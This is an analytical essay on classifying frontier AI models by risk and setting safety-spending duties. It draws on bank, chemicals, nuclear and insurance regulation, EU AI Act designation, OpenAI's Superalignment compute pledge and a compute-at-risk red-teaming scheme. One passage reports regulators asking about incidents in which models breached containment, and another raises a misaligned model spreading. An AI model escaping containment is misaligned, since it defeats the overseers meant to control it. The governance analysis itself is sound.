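Model A took 3×10^25 FLOP to train but is mediocre at everything dangerous. Its developer knew from its plans that the model would exceed the threshold, so it had to notify the Commission before training began. It had no test results then, and it may well have forecast that the model would be good, because a company rarely spends that much on a model it expects to be mediocre.

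Months later, the tests show that Model A is weak. This is excellent evidence, but under Article 52 the developer presents its arguments with the notification. The formal reassessment after six months is only for designated models, and Model A is in the class because of its compute, not by designation. The developer might still persuade the Commission to look again, but neither the article nor the guidelines describes a procedure for this. The default may therefore not correct the false alarms that tests could most easily expose.

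If the Commission does consider the results, Model A has a fair chance. At the growth rate used earlier, the largest training run of 2026 would use about 6.4×10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times as much as Model A. But the legal test compares general capabilities, not only dangerous ones. If Model A were outstanding at translation and mathematics, its developer would have to make the harder argument that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk.

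Model B, which is skilled at hacking, was trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, so its developer doesn't have to notify anyone. Somebody else has to notice the model and bring it to the panel or the Commission. The annex gives mixed support for designation. The case rests mostly on Model B's test results, autonomy and tools, since its compute is unremarkable and it may have few parameters and users. The Commission would have to decide that exceptional skill in one field is "equivalent" to the capabilities or impact of the most advanced models. It would also have to show that Model B is a general-purpose model, which could be difficult if Model B did nothing except hack.

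The strict duties would start only when the Commission told the developer about the designation. If the developer had already published the model's weights, attackers could keep using their copies.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a narrower power of designation. The threshold for joining an American industry regulator would be 10^26 FLOP, and officials could also designate new companies "plainly structured to evade the rules". That power would discourage developers from splitting up their training runs, but it wouldn't cover Model B, whose developer isn't evading anything. Thomas wants a government supervisor to control the threshold because established companies would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage.

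### The Commission's record so far

The Commission doesn't seem to have used these powers yet. Its announcements about the panel and its guidance for developers don't mention any designated model, successful rebuttal or qualified alert. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the higher class, but the list doesn't appear alongside its notification instructions.

The enforcement the Commission has announced concerns other matters. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, about safety, security and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel later contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. Both companies are among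 the largest developers, so these requests don't show whether the panel would find a dangerous model at a small developer.

There are several innocent explanations for the lack of disputes. The panel is only a few months old. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so they have less reason to contest the class now. The Commission also prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It could settle a disagreement there without announcing it.

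Still, a power to reclassify is worth little if officials don't use it, which is Petrou's complaint about American bank regulators.

### The score for the world's largest banks

Finance has older examples of these combinations. The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole financial system, so the Basel Committee requires such banks to hold extra capital. It identifies them with a score based on their share of the activity of about 75 of the world's largest banks. For each indicator, such as payments or cross-border lending,

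score = (the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial companies, complexity, cross-border activity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. The average of the five category scores determines how much extra capital the bank must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

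| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Suppose a bank with $600 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 300, 250, 150, 250 and 225 in the five categories. Its average is 235, so it needs capital of 1.5 percent, or $9 billion. If it reduces its complexity score by 12 percent, from 250 to 220, its average falls to 229 and it needs only 1 percent, or $6 billion.

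Supervisors can override the score, but the Committee wants them to do so only in exceptional cases. On the first list, in 2011, 27 banks qualified by score and national supervisors added two more by judgement. The extra capital requirement is a minimum, and countries may set a higher one. The United States, for example, calculates a second score that takes account of unstable short-term funding, and applies whichever score's requirement is higher.

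Many of the indicators have traditionally used year-end figures, so a bank could shrink in December and grow again in January, a practice called window dressing. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a paper by European Central Bank economists, found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year, and that banks with more to gain from a lower score made larger reductions. Berry, Khan and Rezende found in a Federal Reserve note that American banks mainly cut their derivatives contracts in the fourth quarter.

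In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of December figures. Supervisors see banks' figures during the year, so they could also have used their judgement to move a bank up if its December figures looked unusual. But the rule reserves judgement for exceptional cases, and many banks lower their December figures every year, so a better metric is the more practical remedy.

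Because the scores are shares of a total, the Committee doesn't have to raise the threshold as banks grow. But a bank's score falls if its competitors grow faster, even though its own failure would do just as much harm as before. China's proposed top-ten test for AI models has the same drawback.

### The deposit insurer's 15 points

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, sets each large bank's insurance premium using a score that officials can adjust up or down within a limit. Examiners' CAMELS ratings make up 30 percent of the main part of the score. Measures of how well the bank could withstand asset losses make up 50 percent, and measures of how well it could withstand a loss of funding make up 20 percent. The FDIC then multiplies the result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed.

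Officials can add or subtract up to 15 points if they think the formula has missed something important. The final score, *S*, determines the basic premium. Under the rates that took effect in 2023, the premium in hundredths of a percent is

5 + 27 × (1.4245 × (*S*/100)³ − 0.0385)

for scores between 30 and 90, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 32. For a bank that pays premiums on $100 billion, the adjustment can have these effects:

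| Officials' adjustment | Final score | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| −15 points | 45 | $75 million |
| None | 60 | $123 million |
| +15 points | 75 | $202 million |

Officials can therefore use the 15 points to cut this bank's premium by 39 percent or raise it by 65 percent. But they can't move a bank with a score of 40 to the maximum premium, however worried they are.

The FDIC has to justify any adjustment to a bank's score, and it gives the bank notice and a chance to respond before raising the score. Limiting these adjustments also fits the research on clinicians who made predictions worse when they were free to overrule a formula. It is hard to tell whether the adjustments make the scores more accurate, because the FDIC keeps individual banks' scores confidential. The formula also depends partly on opinion, because one test the FDIC used when designing it was how well the scores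 matched its experts' ranking of how large banks had come through the 2008 crisis.

A limit of this kind works well when the metric is roughly right. It would work poorly for correcting training compute, which can rank a dangerous model far below a harmless one. An adjustment of fifteen points might be far too small to put Model B in the high class.

### Designating companies that aren't banks

Insurers and other financial companies can also endanger the financial system. Since 2010 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, has been able to designate such companies for Federal Reserve supervision.

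Under its 2012 guidance, the council reviewed a company in two further stages if it had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt or assets worth more than 15 times its capital. Designation then required a two-thirds vote that included the Treasury Secretary's. The council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife.

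GE Capital responded by selling more than half its assets, and the council lifted its designation in 2016. This is one of the clearest cases of a designation reducing the risk it was meant to address, although GE also had commercial reasons to sell.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council hadn't assessed how likely the company was to get into financial trouble and partly because it hadn't considered what designation would cost. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no companies on the list.

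The council has also kept changing its method. In 2019 it decided to look first at risky activities across the industry, and to designate a company only if the benefits justified the costs. In 2023 it dropped both requirements, and in 2026 it proposed changing its approach again. To know whether it will face stricter supervision, a company therefore has to predict both its own balance sheet and who will run the Treasury.

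This history suggests that a supervisor's burden of proof can become very heavy when the harm is rare. The council faced a company with good lawyers and had to defend a judgement about a crisis that hadn't happened. The Commission could have the same difficulty if it designated Model B before anyone had used it in an attack.

### Chemicals by the tonne

Both AI and bank regulators have trouble with thresholds where a small change in a number has large consequences. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, uses several thresholds so that the change at each one is smaller. A company must register a substance if it makes or imports at least a tonne of it a year, and the testing duties increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

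| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the company has to add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic physical properties, skin irritation, tests for mutations in bacteria |
| 10 | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for harm to reproduction, a chemical safety report |
| 100 | A 90-day toxicity study, tests for harm to unborn animals, long-term tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 | Further reproduction studies and tests on a second species |

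Tonnage is a proxy for how many people and animals will come into contact with a substance. It is a poor measure of how dangerous the substance is, just as training compute is a poor measure of hacking skill. REACH therefore has a separate procedure for "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in the environment, which applies whatever the tonnage. A national authority, or the EU's chemicals agency acting for the Commission, proposes a substance, and a committee of national experts can list it by unanimous agreement. If the committee is not unanimous, the Commission decides.

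The burden of proof shifts from authorities to companies as the consequences become more serious. Authorities must make the case for listing a substance. If the EU later puts it on a stricter list, companies that want to keep using it must apply for permission and justify their request.

The two procedures have worked at very different speeds. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, while the list of substances of very high concern had about 250 entries by 2025. The gap shows how few cases experts can handle this way. It doesn't measure how many substances the committee has missed, because most registered substances may not belong on the list.

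A different weakness of the tonnage bands is the quality of the information that companies supply. When the chemicals agency checked several hundred registrations in 2018, about three quarters lacked important safety data. The agency deliberately looks for suspicious registrations, so the share across all registrations was probably lower. But many companies had evidently registered in the right band without doing all the work it required.

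Stepped duties would help with Model B. Suppose an AI law required a short set of safety tests at 10^24 FLOP, a full evaluation at 10^25 and an outside audit at 10^26. Model B would face the short tests, and if one of them covered hacking, the result could trigger a review by an expert panel. The panel would then have a specific reason to look at the model and some evidence to start from. Many harmless models would also face more tests, so the tests in the lowest band would have to be cheap.

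### Coloured indicators for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined metrics and inspections since 2000. Each plant reports performance indicators, and the NRC rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. One indicator counts sudden unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. It turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A reactor with four such shutdowns in 6,500 hours has a rate of 4 × 7,000 / 6,500, or about 4.3, so the indicator is white.

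Inspectors use the same colours for the problems they find. For many reactor problems, they estimate how much each one raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor's core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. The colours then go into a table called the action matrix, which determines how closely the NRC watches the plant.

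| Results | Usual response |
|---|---|
| All green | Normal inspections |
| One or two white | A further inspection of the causes and the company's repairs |
| One yellow, or several white in the same area | A broader inspection |
| One red, or several serious problems | An extensive inspection and close attention from senior officials |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

An operator can challenge a serious finding before it becomes final, and the NRC has to support the colour with evidence. People judge how serious the problem is, but once the colours are settled, officials have to follow the matrix in responding unless a senior manager approves a departure. Limiting their discretion in this way is a good protection against the kind of hesitation seen at Silicon Valley Bank.

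The system failed early on. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and nothing in the plant's indicators pointed to the corrosion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the problem. The NRC later gave more weight to a plant's safety culture, which is harder to measure.

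In 2006 the same auditors found that oversight had improved, but that about 97 percent of inspection findings were green. The colours therefore do little to distinguish one ordinary plant from another, though the high share of greens may not reflect leniency, since most problems at well-run plants are probably minor. In 2013 the auditors reported that the number of minor findings varied considerably between the NRC's regions, and that the NRC didn't fully know why. Inspectors still judged differently despite sharing a scale, as state and federal bank examiners did.

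An AI supervisor could copy the fixed responses more easily than the colours. Nuclear engineers can estimate how a faulty pump changes the probability of an accident because they know how the pump, its backups and the reactor work together. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for a flaw in an AI model's safeguards. But a supervisor could still decide in advance that, for example, one confirmed theft of model weights leads to an inspection within a week.

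### Choosing a design

The number of cases limits how much a supervisor can ask of its experts. A panel that can review 20 models a year can manage the 5 to 15 developers that the drafters of the EU's code expected, as long as each releases only one or two important models. It would need more than eight years to review the 165 models that, according to one forecast, will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Officials can look at every model and treat the metric as one piece of evidence when there are few cases, but a contestable default or stepped duties make better use of the experts' time when there are many.

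The more accurately a metric ranks models by risk, the less experts should be able to depart from it. If it usually ranks them correctly, a limited adjustment like the FDIC's can correct its smaller errors without letting officials ignore it. If it often ranks them in the wrong order, experts need the power to move a model all the way from the low class to the high one. They also need a way to find those models, for example through cheap tests for smaller models or reports from outside researchers. A trigger based on a poor metric is the worst choice when missing a high-risk model could do serious harm.

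The burden of proof should depend on whether the harm can be undone. If a supervisor can correct a mistake by withdrawing a model or compensating the victims, it can reasonably leave a model of uncertain risk in the low-risk class and wait for evidence. If the harm is irreversible, waiting could do far more harm than a few months of unnecessary duties. The developer should then have to prove that its model belongs in the low-risk class, and the strict duties should apply until it does.

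These conditions can favour different methods. A supervisor may face hundreds of models, a metric that tracks risk poorly and a small chance of irreversible harm. It then can't review every model thoroughly or safely ignore those below the threshold. It could use stepped tests to choose which models the experts review, and let the experts move a model to a higher risk class immediately but require stronger evidence to move one to a lower class. Mistakes often can't be corrected after release, particularly if the developer publishes the weights, so the tests and the review would have to come before it.

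## How much a developer must spend on safety

Most safety duties that come with a risk class don't specify how much the developer must spend on them. A law can set a figure, such as a share of the research budget, or leave the amount to a supervisor's judgement.

### Money, work or results

Lawmakers first have to decide what they want to require. They can make a developer spend a given amount, do certain safety work, or reach a certain level of safety. For protecting a model's weights from theft, the requirements might look like this:

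| Requirement | Example | What the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Spend $100 million a year on security | The accounts |
| Work | Have two people approve every copy of the weights | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Result | Keep out a skilled team of hired attackers for three months | Whether the attackers got in |

A spending requirement is the easiest kind of rule to write, but it can encourage waste. Suppose one developer can keep attackers from stealing its model weights for $50 million a year, and another needs $150 million. If both must spend $100 million, the first has to spend $50 million more than it needs, while the second can meet the requirement before its weights are secure. Requiring specific work is more directly tied to safety, though a procedure written for this year's models may not suit next year's.

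When lawmakers require a result, each developer can choose the cheapest way to achieve it. This works when somebody can test the result, as the hired attackers do. Nobody can test in this way whether a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million, so for the worst dangers lawmakers mostly have to require spending or work instead.

Several proposals for AI safety spending borrow from bank capital rules, but capital absorbs losses after they happen, whereas safety spending is meant to prevent them. A million dollars of testing might prevent a billion-dollar disaster or find nothing. Regulators can therefore calculate how large a loss a bank can survive with capital of 8 percent, but not how large an accident a developer would prevent by spending 8 percent of its budget on safety. Money set aside to compensate victims would be more like bank capital.

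### A fixed share of the research budget

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and 24 co-authors. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, and cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure is based on the view that safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding, not on a calculation of how much research would make AI safe.

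The table also includes a share of 20 percent, the portion of its computing power that OpenAI once promised to safety. The calculations use an assumed cost of $3 million a year for each safety researcher, including their computing power.

| Share | $10 billion budget | Researchers | $100 billion budget | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | 670 | $20 billion | 6,700 |
| One third | $3.33 billion | 1,100 | $33.3 billion | 11,100 |

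A developer can reach the required share by moving money from its other research or by adding to its total budget. Suppose it spends $1 billion of a $10 billion budget on safety. It could move $2.33 billion from its other research to safety. Or it could keep the other $9 billion where it is and add $3.5 billion to safety, for a total of $4.5 billion, which wouldn't slow the other work. With a budget of $100 billion and the same proportions, it would have to move $23.3 billion or add $35 billion.

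The best argument for a compulsory share is that it applies to competitors too. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that if one company alone moves computing power from capabilities to safety, it risks falling behind its rivals. A common minimum removes much of that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

But a research budget is a poor guide to how much safety work a company needs. If a developer's budget grows from $10 billion to $100 billion because chips have become scarce and expensive, its models may be no more dangerous. The developer might also struggle to spend the required safety money well. The 11,100 researchers in the table are about as many people as four of the leading developers employ in total, although a developer could spend much of the money on computing power instead.

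*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra for safety research must come from one or both of the other uses. Taking it from customers reduces the service they get now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. If customers would gain a lot from those better models, they lose less from reduced service now than from the delay. If they would gain less, some of the computing power should come from capability research too.

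In Gan's baseline, safety work funded from the customers' share and concentrated early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. These percentages depend on assumptions about how much a unit of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. Gan's more useful result is that, among the constant shares tested, choosing one before knowing how well safety research works was only slightly worse than choosing afterwards, unless the safety work also made models more capable. This partly answers the objection that it is too early to choose a share, but the exception is important because a lot of safety work does make models more capable.

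### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and announced a team called Superalignment to lead the research. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had already written publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". According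 to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the fourth year. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount didn't grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then, and its capacity tripled every year. Reserving 20 units each year would give safety 20 percent of capacity in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth.

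OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to a problem rather than to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted some of their work toward its commitment. This doesn't explain why managers refused so many requests, but it would have made a breach hard for an auditor to prove. A law would have to specify the base, the period and the kinds of work that count.

### Which research counts

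The hardest part to specify is which kinds of work count as safety. In this invented $10 billion budget, the last column shows the total safety share if the work in that row and every row above it counts.

| Work | Cost | Safety share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities, and research on controlling models | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| Protecting weights and computers from attackers | $0.7 billion | 12% |
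| Filters and monitoring in products | $0.8 billion | 20% |
| Training models to follow instructions reliably | $1.5 billion | 35% |
| All other research | $6.5 billion | |

Each of the first four rows could reasonably count as safety work. A model that ignores its instructions can be dangerous, but it also sells badly, so the developer would pay for most of the fourth row even if no law required it. This developer already spends more than a third of its budget on safety under the broadest definition, but is $2.83 billion short under the narrowest. It could make up most of that difference by relabelling projects, which would take little more than some accounting work.

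There is good evidence that companies relabel expenses when it saves them money. China cut the profit tax from 25 to 15 percent for companies that qualified as high-tech, partly by spending more than a set share of their sales on research. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied companies' tax records in a 2021 article in the American Economic Review and estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of reported research spending. The rule did increase real research spending, but officials who trusted the reports would have greatly overestimated its effect.

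There are so few large AI developers that a supervisor could audit all of them every year. An ordinary auditor can confirm that a developer bought the chips and paid the salaries. But deciding whether an experiment was safety research takes someone who understands the experiment, and two such people may disagree. Enforcing a fixed share of spending on safety therefore takes a good deal of expert judgement, even though the threshold is a number.

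The supervisor could reduce the disagreements by publishing a list of spending categories and requiring a separate figure for each. Outsiders who doubted that product filters should count could then subtract that figure.

### What developers disclose

Developers have published very little about their safety spending. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

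This figure is useful, but it covers a single week, and the company itself decided what counted. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company. It also expects these numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

The 6 percent is not directly comparable with the proposed third, because the first is a share of computing power and the second a share of money. Suppose computing power makes up 70 percent of a research budget and staff 30 percent. If 6 percent of the computing power and 20 percent of the staff costs go to safety, the share of the whole budget is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20, or about 10 percent, which is much more than 6 percent but still less than a third.

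Headcounts have similar problems. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion column from March 2026, reports an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent, work full-time on safety. Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn profiles and interpreted safety broadly enough to include people on temporary fellowships. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic objected that it spreads safety work across its main teams. That may well be true, but claims about safety spending are hardest for outsiders to check when the work is spread out in this way.

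### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes safety spending requirements that rise with a model's estimated risk, much as a bank's required capital rises with its risk-weighted assets. A fixed share, by contrast, is the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, for example as research assistants. These models are often more advanced than those on sale, and few laws apply to them.

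The main measure, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is training compute, adjusted for better methods. *A* is autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system so far. *R* is reach, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

The second measure counts the hours that red-teamers have spent on the model, multiplying each hour by one factor for the tester's independence and another for their access. The access factor is 1 for full access to the model's weights and 0.2 for access only through the public interface. The third measure is a robustness score from 0 to 1, which reflects how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its developer's policies and uses tools with restraint when people try to mislead it or give it long tasks.

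Mehta applies these measures to an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a large company. The model's training compute is 3×10^26 FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has broad access to tools. The true value could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, since the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do. Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it can write to a system that the company's products depend on.

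The best estimate of Model X's compute-at-risk is 3×10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15×10^25. Because the developer has not disclosed the exact figures, Mehta uses the upper end of each range instead, which gives 3×10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4×10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5×10^25, so Model X falls in it, though it would not under the best estimate.

For models in that tier, the example requires 1,000 weighted hours of red-teaming:

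| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X is 412 weighted hours short of the requirement. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks. The developer has to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and pay for an independent evaluation. The developer also may not add users or tools.

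Developers have a good reason to give outsiders access, because an hour of work counts for more when outsiders do it, and more still when they have full access. To make up the missing 412 hours, the developer's own team would need to work about 1,370 more hours. The national institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, but only 412 with full access to the model's weights.

At $500 an hour, the most expensive of these options would cost less than $700,000, whereas a fixed share of one third would take $3.33 billion from a $10 billion budget. The formula mainly determines what work the developer must do and what the model may not do in the meantime. Most of the cost would probably come from the restrictions on the model.

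Mehta attributes the strict tier to the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools, but the example doesn't clearly show this. If the developer had disclosed everything about the tools and the model's autonomy had turned out to be exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still have been 3×10^26 × 0.70 × 0.25, or 5.25×10^25, just above the threshold. More certainty about the model's reach would have helped the developer more.

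### Isolated models and other gaps

Because the formula multiplies its three factors, a very capable but completely isolated model would have a compute-at-risk close to zero. But its reach could grow within a day if somebody connected it to other systems. Mehta therefore gives any model above a capability threshold a small minimum *R*, and recalculates the score whenever the model's reach changes.

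The proposal doesn't give a value for this minimum. In the example, a fully autonomous model with the same training compute would need a reach of about 0.17 to enter the strictest tier. That is higher than the best estimate for Model X, which already has 400 users, so a small minimum would leave an isolated model in a lower tier.

Compute-at-risk can understate the danger of small models. Model B, the skilled hacker from earlier sections, took only 6×10^24 FLOP to train. Even with the highest possible autonomy and reach, its compute-at-risk would be about an eighth of the threshold for the strictest tier. Mehta also lets the supervisor tighten controls at once when a model crosses a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, which would cover Model B if someone tested it.

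A model's autonomy and reach scores also depend on other companies' models. If a competitor doubles the reach of the world's most widely deployed model, Model X's reach score and compute-at-risk both fall by half, although Model X hasn't changed. A separate mechanism could offset this. When capabilities across the industry rise quickly, an index would prompt officials to decide whether to tighten every large developer's requirements.

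Developers would have an incentive to game all three measures. Mehta suggests using standard tables to assign autonomy and reach, publishing both the developer's score and the standard one, and requiring outside audits with penalties for false reports. These safeguards follow the limits that regulators placed on banks' own risk models.

Mehta acknowledges the proposal's weaknesses. The thresholds and weights are illustrative, the study contains no experiments, and the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot because no American agency has the power to impose it. Auditors have no balance sheet of AI capabilities to check, and investors don't continually reprice a developer's risk as they do a bank's. A central bank can lend money if a bank's buffers fail, but nobody could do anything comparable once a misaligned model had spread.

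The most serious objection, which Mehta raises, is that the scores are estimates based on other estimates, so the scheme could create a false sense of safety. The reply is that officials should test and correct the measures in exercises before relying on them. That seems a fair defence of a pilot, but it would be a weak basis for a law that set large requirements now.

### Judging whether resources are appropriate

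Measure 8.2 of the EU's code requires "appropriate" resources for managing risk but leaves the amount to judgement. A developer's management bodies must oversee the allocation. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. It lists detailed steps that let a developer presume it has assigned responsibilities properly, but it has no such list for resources.

In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret these duties. The report focuses on the assignment of responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and covers resources in less depth. A developer will therefore find it hard to predict whether 50 safety staff are enough.

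A supervisor could still assess resources without choosing a number in advance, by looking for signs that the responsible people have too little. It could ask:

- which requests for staff, money or computing power managers refused, and why;
- which planned tests the developer shortened or skipped before a release;
- how long known weaknesses stayed open;
- whether similar developers with similar models needed much more or much less.

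By asking the first question, a supervisor would have learned of the dispute at OpenAI within a few months. The record of refused requests would have shown that the Superalignment team wasn't getting the chips it asked for, without anyone having to settle what 20 percent meant. The supervisor would then have had to judge whether the refusals were reasonable, since most research teams want more chips than they get.

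The method can miss underspending. A safety team that expects refusals may stop making requests, and a developer with no serious safety team will have no refused requests at all. Comparing the developer with others helps, unless they all spend too little.

### The minimum for closing a nuclear reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines a formula with a detailed estimate to set how much a reactor's owner must save for cleaning up the site. The owner has to save the money while the reactor is running, because a closed plant is still radioactive but no longer earns anything. The money usually goes into a trust that the company can't use for anything else.

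The formula for the minimum depends on the type of reactor and its size. For a pressurised-water reactor with a thermal power of *P* megawatts, between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is

75 + 0.0088 × *P*

The owner multiplies this starting amount by 0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*, where *L*, *E* and *B* are the current costs of labour, energy and waste burial divided by their 1986 costs. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, the starting amount is $101.4 million. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial twelve times as much, the multiplier is 4.98 and the minimum is about $505 million.

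An owner can use an estimate for its own site instead, but while the reactor is running the total can't be lower than the formula's minimum. The owner must submit a preliminary cost estimate about five years before the planned closure, and a detailed one for the site after the reactor has shut down. The formula therefore matters most when closure is decades away, and judgement replaces it as people learn more.

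The minimum can be much too low. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office compared the formula's minimum with site-specific estimates for 12 reactors. The minimum covered 57 to 76 percent of the estimated cost for five of them and 84 to 103 percent for the other seven.

An AI law could use the same arrangement for safety work, setting a minimum number of weighted red-teaming hours by formula and letting a developer substitute its own test plan if the plan was at least as demanding. But the developer's plan would be a much less reliable guide to the true cost than the reactor owner's estimate. Engineers have closed reactors before and know what the work involves, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the tasks that would make an advanced AI model safe.

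### Liability and insurance

If liability law makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause, the developer has a reason to keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected damages, so nobody has to tell it how much to spend.

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. A safety measure that costs $40 million a year would halve the risk, preventing $50 million of expected damage a year. A developer that had to pay for all the damage its model caused would therefore adopt the measure.

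Insurance turns this calculation into a price. An insurer that covered the full damage would charge at least $100 million a year, and could charge $50 million less to a developer that adopted the measure. The insurer would still use both metrics and experts to estimate the risk, but its own money would be at stake, whereas a supervisor loses nothing directly if its estimate is wrong. The insurer could also send inspectors and refuse to cover developers that wouldn't cooperate.

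However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and competition for customers could tempt them to charge too little. Friedman treats commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as a future possibility.

Liability also gives a developer too little incentive to spend on safety when the damage exceeds what it can pay. If the developer in the example has only $20 billion, its expected payment is $20 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $10 million. It won't spend $40 million to do that, although the measure's benefit to society clearly exceeds its cost. An insurance policy that pays out at most $20 billion would have the same problem.

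Friedman proposes that the other leading AI companies should pay whatever the responsible company can't. A formula would set each company's contribution according to its riskiness, using figures such as compute, parameter count and AI revenue. In the example, the other companies would face an expected bill of $80 million a year, and the safety measure would save them $40 million. The developer would save another $10 million, and the combined $50 million is more than the measure costs. The other companies therefore have a reason to press the developer to adopt the measure, or to help pay for it.

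Developers could also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, with lower contributions for safer members. But the formula would have to measure risk well, or they would gain more by reducing their parameter counts than by making their models safer.

Sharing the cost might encourage recklessness, since a company could expect its rivals to pay for part of a disaster. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also admits that it may sometimes be better to keep that company in business, for example if it is close to an important safety discovery. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, because the other companies owe nothing unless a court first finds somebody liable.

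American nuclear operators already share costs similarly under the Price-Anderson Act. Each site has about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors must contribute, which would bring the total to about $16 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, a thousand times as much, and warns that AI could help somebody release a worse virus. No group of companies could pay for damage on that scale, so the prospect of paying gives them too little reason to prevent it.
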